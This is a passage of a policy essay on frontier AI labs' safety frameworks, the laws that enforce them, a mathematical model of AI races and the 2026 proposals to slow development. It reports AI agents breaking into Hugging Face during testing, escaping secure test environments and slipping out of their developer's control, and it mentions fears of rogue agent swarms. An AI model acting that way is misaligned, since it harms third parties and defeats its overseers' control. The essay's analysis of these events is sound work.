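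A few more companies signed later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve published policies, from companies including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Mistral and Samsung signed in Seoul but are not on the list. The commitments were voluntary, and nothing happened to companies that missed the deadline. Still, the number of published policies rose from one in September 2023 to twelve, and lawmakers later had specific commitments they could write into law.

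### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic modelled the safety levels in its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on those of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The company committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels" (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025).

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the policy led it to apply its third level of safeguards, including filters against help with biological weapons, because its tests couldn't rule out that the model needed them. Eight days earlier, it had narrowed that level's security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. The change may have been sensible, since few companies can stop a determined and skilled employee, but making it just before Anthropic had to meet the standard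 made the standard look less binding.

The largest change came in February 2026 with version 3.0, in which Anthropic dropped its promise to stop regardless of what its competitors do. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) opens with recommendations for the whole industry and keeps them separate from the company's own plans. Anthropic committed to publishing a roadmap of its safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review of some of the reports.

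Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to reinforce what had worked, improve what hadn't and make its decisions more transparent. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME he thought that stopping training wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic's competitors carried on. According to TIME, the company would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

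Anthropic promises to delay if it is ahead and the danger is serious, whereas OpenAI's Charter promised to stop if a careful rival was ahead. Neither promise has much effect when the leading labs are level, which is when the race is most dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. It welcomes the roadmap and risk reports, but says they still rely largely on Anthropic's own reporting. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. GovAI is right that a promise nobody intends to keep is worthless. But the original promise was meant for a situation in which stopping would be expensive, and Anthropic withdrew it as that situation approached.

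Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0, and still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

### OpenAI's framework and the Astra model

OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it said it did so because safety will depend more on having the right real-world safeguards as models become more capable. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead rely on its terms of service, restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and watch for abuse.

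Fortune also presented the new rules on release as a loosening. OpenAI had earlier refused to release any model above "medium" risk and would now consider releasing "high risk" ones with suitable precautions. The change is smaller than it sounds, because a model with highly dangerous abilities could already be rated medium risk if its safeguards were good enough. The permission to relax requirements in response to a rival was a clearer loosening.

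One critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thought the new version was better organised and praised it for covering the risk that a misaligned model does harm inside the company, but complained that OpenAI hadn't stated how confident it must be that its safeguards work, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

The weakness that mattered most in practice was that OpenAI hadn't written the safeguards for models at Critical, the top level of its scale. It planned to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026, a few weeks after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that a coming model, Astra, might have reached Critical in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed its training and said it would rewrite the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in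 an era of cyber-critical capabilities* lists the areas it was strengthening, including the security of its research systems and the monitoring of models' written reasoning.

OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Four days later, its *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating. The company had concluded that Astra, with the right tools, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

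Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was improvising safeguards when it should have been following rules written in advance. OpenAI can reply that it paused some of its work to its own disadvantage, and that it described the safeguards for Astra when it announced the rating. Both points are fair to some extent. The framework did make OpenAI slow down, which the Charter has never done. But the main advantage of a written threshold is that a company decides what to do before it has a valuable model waiting, and OpenAI lost that advantage for the most dangerous category. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new framework by early December.

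However, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces that four outside organizations, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, will assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI is also calling for rules that would bind its competitors. Altman and Brockman have proposed shared thresholds that no lab could pass without showing that its safeguards were adequate, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). They did not specify the exact threshold. Like Kaplan, they argue that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground.

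### Google DeepMind's additions

Google DeepMind's framework has mostly become more detailed and somewhat stricter. The Google DeepMind (2024) version covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. The Google DeepMind (2025) revision added ways to detect a model that deceives its developers. It came out on 4 February 2025, the same day Google announced AI principles that no longer included its ban on weapons.

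Version 3.0, that September, added the risk of harmful manipulation, which is similar to the persuasion risk that OpenAI had just stopped tracking. Google DeepMind said it wanted to match its response to the severity of each risk and had sharpened its definitions to identify the most critical threats. Version 3.1, from April 2026, introduced an earlier set of warning levels. As *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains, these require the lab to assess and reduce a risk once it becomes significant, before it is critical. The lab also raised its security standard for models that people might misuse, to better protect those models against insiders and well-funded criminals.

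These are real improvements, but Google DeepMind had less to loosen because it never made a promise to stop as firm as Anthropic's original one. The three companies' revisions have generally added risks, tests and published reports to the frameworks, while the promises to stop have become weaker or more conditional.

### What the frameworks inherited

Some of the people behind the frameworks were at OpenAI when it wrote the Charter. Holden Karnofsky was on OpenAI's board in 2018, helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, and later joined Anthropic. METR grew out of a research centre that Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI in 2018, runs Anthropic, which published the first framework.

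The central idea, a threshold that triggers safeguards, is even older. It is a more precise version of Shane Legg's 2009 plan to leave the hardest safety work until a team had made serious progress. It has the same flaw, because the lab must do that work when it has the most to lose by pausing development.

Recent events and governments had more influence on the list of dangers. OpenAI didn't mention biological weapons or hacking in the Charter, but both are central to all three frameworks. This is partly because models became good enough at biology and programming to make these risks urgent. Officials also find them easier to discuss than superintelligence, since governments already have agencies that deal with them.

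Today's safety frameworks largely leave out one of the founders' main fears, that AGI would give too much power to whoever controls it. DeepMind's founders wanted limits on military use and a board to control AGI, and OpenAI promised in its Charter not to help anyone "unduly concentrate power". The frameworks cover what a model might do or help a criminal do, but they don't limit how much power the company that owns the model may gain or which governments it may sell to.

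### What the law now enforces

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law doesn't set the risk thresholds in these frameworks, and a company may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change.

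OpenAI has separated the safety promises it must keep by law from the rest. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet California's law, SB 53, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included practices that went beyond legal requirements. Not For Private Gain calls the new framework a watered-down version. The new framework leaves out the rule that OpenAI must stop development at the Critical level, and it mostly covers models released to the public, though the Hugging Face attack involved unreleased ones. Penalties under SB 53 depend on this weaker document.

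Vague wording is another problem, because a company that writes its own rules can usually interpret them to permit what it has done. Critics alleged in early 2026 that OpenAI had broken California's law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model with High ability in cybersecurity, without the protections against misalignment that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods.

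The EU's AI Act has larger penalties. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and following the voluntary code of practice is one way to show that they have. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's largest case against an AI lab relies on much older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it tested experimental models under strict control, failed to follow its own internal policies, and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the state wins, companies may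 be held liable for their public assurances about safety, even those that no AI law requires, and their lawyers may advise them to give fewer.

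## Did founding labs for safety start a race?

People who feared AGI founded or funded three of the companies that are now closest to building it. The founder of the Singularity Institute introduced DeepMind to its first large investor. OpenAI's founders feared what Google and DeepMind would do with AGI, and in 2021 a group that no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders started Anthropic. Each group meant to be more careful than the one before, but its company became another competitor. Critics conclude that these people did a good deal to start the dangerous race they wanted to prevent.

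The charge fits DeepMind least well. Legg was worried about AGI, but Hassabis started the company mainly because he wanted to build AGI. The charge fits OpenAI very well, because Altman and Musk explained in emails why they were founding it. The splitting continued after Anthropic. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence.

### How Anthropic began

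Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president of research and his sister Daniela was its vice-president of safety and policy before they left to start Anthropic. At least nine other OpenAI employees joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Anthropic (2021) described itself that May as an AI safety and research company that would make large models more reliable, easier to understand and easier to steer. Dario Amodei said the company expected to concentrate on research "in the immediate term".

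Some of the $124 million came from people who had already backed Anthropic's rivals. Jaan Tallinn, who led the funding round, had invested in DeepMind and sat on its board. Dustin Moskovitz had backed Vicarious and, through Open Philanthropy, OpenAI. Eric Schmidt had been Google's chairman when it bought DeepMind.

Anthropic, which by then had about 40 staff, raised $580 million in a second round in 2022. It said Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the round. His Anthropic shares carried no votes. FTX went bankrupt that November, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Together, the two rounds raised about five times as much as OpenAI's nonprofit ever received in donations.

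The journalist Karen Hao gives a more complicated account of the split in her 2025 book *Empire of AI*. Several of those who left felt that Altman had manipulated them over the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3. They also expected the cost of training a leading model to keep rising, so they thought they had to leave soon to be able to compete. Hao adds that Amodei wanted more control over how AI developed. At least one early Anthropic employee considers her unreliable on the company, but her point about cost is hard to dismiss because Amodei and several of his co-founders had published the research behind it. The rising cost would have mattered much less if they had only wanted to study safety on other people's models.

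Anthropic held back at first. It trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and used it for research instead of releasing it. In March 2023 the company wrote that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. Some supporters took this as a promise never to advance the state of the art, though employees have since described it as a strategy for that period.

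A month later TechCrunch reported on a pitch to investors to spend $1 billion over eighteen months on a model ten times as capable as the best then available. By September 2026, Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a share sale laid out a path to a value above $2 trillion, as Basu (2026) notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The prospectus also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

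### A model of the race

Two years before OpenAI was founded, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyzed mathematically how much harm one more competitor does.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

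A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The range μ shows how much skill matters compared with skimping on safety, so when μ is large, a team gains little by skimping.

Suppose there are two teams, μ and e are both 1, neither team knows its own capability or the other's, and both choose a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8 more to it than losing, so it gains about 0.008. The cut also makes a disaster one percentage point more likely if the team wins, which happens about half the time, so it loses about 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team makes the cut. The other team has the same incentive, and both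 keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal.

With five teams, each wins only a fifth of the time, so it pays for its own recklessness less often, and the cutting continues down to 0.2. In general, the teams settle at

$$s = \frac{\mu}{e\,n}$$

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. The table shows it for μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity 0.5, capabilities unknown | Enmity 1, capabilities unknown | Enmity 1, capabilities known to all |
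|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 60% | 80% | 83% |
| 6 | 67% | 83% | 86% |

The formula multiplies the number of teams by their enmity, so doubling either has the same effect. Three half-hostile teams are therefore safer than two fully hostile ones.

A second team also adds far more risk than a sixth. A lone team has no reason to cut corners, so the first rival raises the risk from zero to 50%. Adding a sixth team to five raises it by only about three percentage points. How much harm OpenAI's founders did therefore depends on how many serious competitors there would have been without them.

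The last column of the table is less intuitive. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by e. Say it is 0.3 ahead and e is 1. If it chose a safety level of 0.6, the second team could overtake it by dropping just below 0.3, and would rather have that chance of success than watch a rival win. The leader is secure only at 0.3, where the second team can't overtake it even by giving up all precautions. It is safer for teams not to know each other's capability, because a team that doesn't know the race is close has less reason to gamble.

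Real labs compare their AI systems on public tests every few weeks, so the model's prediction for them is bleak on this point. But the result may not hold in a race that goes on for years. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises newer work by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms repeatedly choose how fast to go. Hidden capabilities make it harder for those firms to keep to a moderate pace, presumably because neither can tell whether the other is going faster.

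### Where the model goes wrong

Armstrong and colleagues call their model simple and suggest a few refinements, such as letting enmity differ from one team to another. Several of its assumptions don't fit the real labs:

- There is one race with one finish. In reality labs have brought out one model after another, and a company that loses one round can win the next.
- Only the winner can cause a disaster. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 did their damage during a test.
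- Teams choose an exact level of risk. Real researchers disagree wildly about the danger, and a lab that underestimates it will take more risk than it means to.
- Every precaution costs speed. Training on human feedback made models better behaved and easier to sell at the same time.
- No team can make another one safer. Labs publish some of their safety methods, and their rivals use them.
- Every team is equally hostile and has the same prospects. Founders of a new lab usually argue that theirs will be different.

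These errors bias the model in different directions. The second means the real danger may be greater than the model implies, while the fourth and fifth leave out the main benefits that people hope for when they found a lab for safety. Because the model excludes those benefits from the start, it can't show that such labs do more harm than good.

Researchers have since relaxed some of the assumptions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the race has many rounds, and teams that follow safety procedures pay a cost and move more slowly. But only the team that ignores the procedures bears the risk, so the model is less suited to a race in which one company's mistake could ruin everybody.

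*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides some evidence from people, who chose between safe and unsafe development in a game against an opponent. Participants responded to the opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. A game can't reproduce the stakes of AGI, but a lab that follows Musk's advice to overestimate its competitors will think it is behind most of the time.

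### What would have happened without these labs?

Deep learning would have taken off without the labs founded for safety. In 2012 a neural network built by Hinton, Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky won the main image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. Google Brain already existed by then. The Chinese company Baidu bid for Hinton's team that December, and a year later Facebook opened its own research lab under Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks. These companies didn't need DeepMind's example to see that the technology was valuable. In 2017 Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

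It is much less clear that anyone else would have spent so much, so early, on making one language model bigger. Hao concludes that no other company, even in Silicon Valley, was ready to spend enormous sums on scaling before ChatGPT. By her account, Jeff Dean urged Google after GPT-3 to pool its computers for one giant model, but Google's leaders didn't agree until ChatGPT's release alarmed them. Researchers at Meta asked for similar resources, and the company refused. A Chinese researcher told her that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for such an ill-defined project, though investors there were keen once they saw what ChatGPT could earn.

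However, within about a year of GPT-2, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft had each trained a language model at least five times its size. Google also had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, which it demonstrated in 2021 but kept from the public. These cases suggest that the technology would have arrived without OpenAI, and that OpenAI mostly affected the timing. But all of them came after GPT-2 and may have been responses to it.

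Critics in the AI safety community particularly blame Anthropic's founders for GPT-3. Hao reports that Amodei wanted to make it as large as possible and train it on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer. Some colleagues preferred to scale up more gradually. Amodei reasoned that OpenAI would gain a long lead, keep the model private for a while and use the time to make it safe.

The lead didn't last. In January 2020, Amodei and his colleagues published a paper showing how reliably models improve with more data, computing power and parameters, and that June OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3. Geoffrey Irving had already brought a memo in favour of large language models from OpenAI to DeepMind, and GPT-3 persuaded DeepMind to devote more resources to them. A plan to gain time by going fast needs secrecy, but OpenAI published its research and, by then, was also selling a product.

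One of these critics guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. In his defence of RLHF, Christiano estimated that holding back ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. The two estimates are compatible because they measure different effects, though nobody can measure either precisely. Several years seems too long, given how many companies had the transformer, the chips and a reason to try, and a few weeks is surely too short for the effect of OpenAI's whole history. One to three years is a reasonable guess.

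Building powerful models sooner might even have been safer. People at OpenAI used to worry about a "hardware overhang", in which researchers waited while chips kept improving, and somebody later scaled up a model so suddenly that society had no time to adjust. Christiano thought in 2023 that this effect had been real, and he guessed that it outweighed all the extra direct work that safety researchers would have done if progress had been slower. But OpenAI's success also greatly increased demand for chips, and manufacturers responded by making more, which made the overhang harder to use up.

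Of these labs' foundings, Anthropic's probably affected the timing least, because GPT-3 already existed and OpenAI was going to build its successor. Its larger effect was to add a strong competitor close behind the leader. The events of 2022 came close to testing the effect on timing. Anthropic had a chatbot months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and kept it private, but the boom still began that November.

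### The case for careful labs at the front

Anthropic's leaders argue that a careful company can change how its competitors behave, but only if it is good enough for them to notice. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". A company that publishes a safety policy puts pressure on its competitors to do the same, and governments can later turn the common practice into law. Safety frameworks spread in roughly this way, though the companies have since weakened some of their promises. Another argument is that safety researchers need access to the most capable models, because some problems may not appear in smaller ones.

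Another defence is that if everyone who worries about AI refused to build it, progress would slow only a little, and the work would be left to the researchers who worry least. This may be right about a single engineer, whom a lab can replace, but the argument is weaker for Amodei or Sutskever, who decided what their colleagues worked on.

The model gives a rough idea of how much a new lab must improve safety to offset the risk it adds. If five fully hostile teams are racing, a sixth raises the risk of disaster from 80% to about 83%. To break even, the newcomer's safety methods would have to prevent about one in twenty-five of the disasters that would otherwise happen, which might be achievable. A second lab that joins a lone developer would have to prevent all of them. The case for founding Anthropic in 2021 was therefore better than the case for founding OpenAI in 2015, when only a few small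 groups were trying to build AGI and most large companies wanted narrower products.

Tallinn defends his investments by saying that well-known founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have raised its first funding without him, and that he spends his profits on AI safety. He accepts that it is fair to ask why someone who fears AI invests in it. The computer engineer Wei Dai also had the chance to invest in Anthropic but declined, partly because he didn't want to signal approval of its plans or become biased in its favour.

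Dai's second reason deserves more attention than it usually gets. Many of the people best able to judge Anthropic have worked for it, funded it or hope to join it. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith describes moving from a major funder of AI safety to a job helping to design Claude's character. People who join the company may do excellent work there, but this leaves fewer independent experts to say whether the race to the top is working.

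Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 because he thought "neither company is acting responsibly" (Fortune, 2026). He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible as they were. OpenAI's founders believed much the same about Google in 2015. If several labs each believe they are the most responsible, they will all hurry, even though at most one of them can be right.

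### When talk of a race helps to cause one

Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race is dangerous even if no race is under way. People who think a rival is about to win have less patience for safety checks and less interest in cooperating, and their preparations alarm the rival. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted researchers to present AI as something everyone could gain from.

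Hassabis and Altman both took the Manhattan Project as a model, and it is an uncomfortable one. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Germany never came close, and most of these scientists kept working on the bomb after Germany surrendered.

Race talk raises what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, because it persuades each team that a rival's victory would be terrible. In their model, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 with three teams doubles the risk of disaster from 33% to 67%. Going from three teams to six would add as much risk. Musk's emails about Hassabis were very likely to raise enmity at OpenAI.

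*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) disputes the usual argument for racing, whose supporters see the contest as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The paper argues that winning may be worth less than it seems, and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race too. If that is right, a country or company can't treat its rival's speed as fixed when it chooses its own.

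*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy, which hinders public debate about the risks, and that it would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety. Officials who cannot bear the idea of falling behind might even accept a more than 10% chance of losing control of AI.

This doesn't mean people should stop mentioning the race. By 2018 labs were competing for researchers and money, and GoodAI held its competition that year on how to avoid a race because it took the problem seriously. The speaker's purpose matters. Altman described a race to Musk in order to enter it. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading labs signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, and asked the government to support a worldwide effort to slow the automation of AI research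 (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

### The 2026 proposals to slow down

That month Hassabis published his plan for a standards body. According to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026), he warned that a commercial and geopolitical race was making AI's risks worse and suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown if it found a serious danger. Imposing a slowdown on everyone at once would avoid the main difficulty, which is that nobody wants to be the only one to stop.

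Under the proposal described in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (Deutscher, 2026), labs would submit their models up to 30 days before a general release, at first voluntarily. The standards body would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology and for signs of deception, and revise its tests every three months. Independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on its board, but companies would supply most of the computers and staff.

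The plan has two weaknesses. The body would depend on the firms it was supposed to restrain. It would also see a model only after the lab had finished it, while most of the hurry comes earlier, during training.

Altman and Amodei also wanted official oversight, but in different forms. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares the three proposals. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a model immediately, as the aviation regulator can ground an aircraft. Altman proposed a US-led international forum that would certify companies and countries and could deny those that didn't comply access to advanced models. None of the three wanted strict rules for AI in general.

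On Saturday 12 September, five days after Coxon announced his resignation, Amodei went further and called for the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of rogue agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet. Altman agreed, and Musk wrote "Dario is right" (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Hassabis also responded favourably. Within nine hours, four companies that rarely agree had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Legg called the idea "worth considering" (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

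The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to end open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. A slowdown would suit a company near the front, since those behind would have less chance to overtake it. It therefore matters what each company gave up, which so far isn't much. The only step Anthropic promised to take regardless of what the other companies did was to give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, and Altman promised the same. This may well make the labs safer, but it doesn't require them to train models more slowly.

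On 18 September four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, in a federal court in California. They want to represent everyone who pays for these services. According to Huamani, they argue that the rivals agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, so customers get less for their money. Amodei had anticipated the antitrust problem and had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to let labs discuss safety. Altman thought the labs could start those discussions without one, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

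Amodei's essay and the three public replies to it may not amount to an agreement, since rivals can support the same idea without promising one another anything. The plaintiffs' more interesting claim is that each company may legally slow down alone, but that the companies may not agree to slow down together. They say that collective restraint lets companies avoid individual responsibility, and their lead lawyer says that AI "could kill us all" if private deals between the companies are left to govern it. In the race model, though, a team that slows down alone loses. Armstrong and colleagues suggested in 2013 that teams could avoid this by agreeing to be safer, which is roughly what the plaintiffs call illegal.

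Companies do sometimes pause alone. OpenAI slowed the training of its Astra model in August, and Fortune reported a second pause in late September after its agents had again escaped from a secure test environment. Each pause followed an alarming failure. A company has a harder time explaining to its investors why it should stop before anything has gone wrong.

On 29 September, President Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. According to Basu, the accord is voluntary and provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", with outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. Trump called it "morally binding". In Basu's summary, the companies were to press ahead and police themselves. The US government could instead have allowed the labs to coordinate or ordered all of them to slow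 down. Amodei signed the accord and told reporters that it was only "a start".

In a later stage of his own plan, democratic countries would agree on safety standards and then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He had earlier doubted that this could work, because he thought authoritarian countries would keep going if everyone else slowed down. Within days of the accord, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had ruled out such cooperation, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. American labs can therefore still justify hurrying as Altman did to Musk in 2015, but with China as the rival instead of Google.
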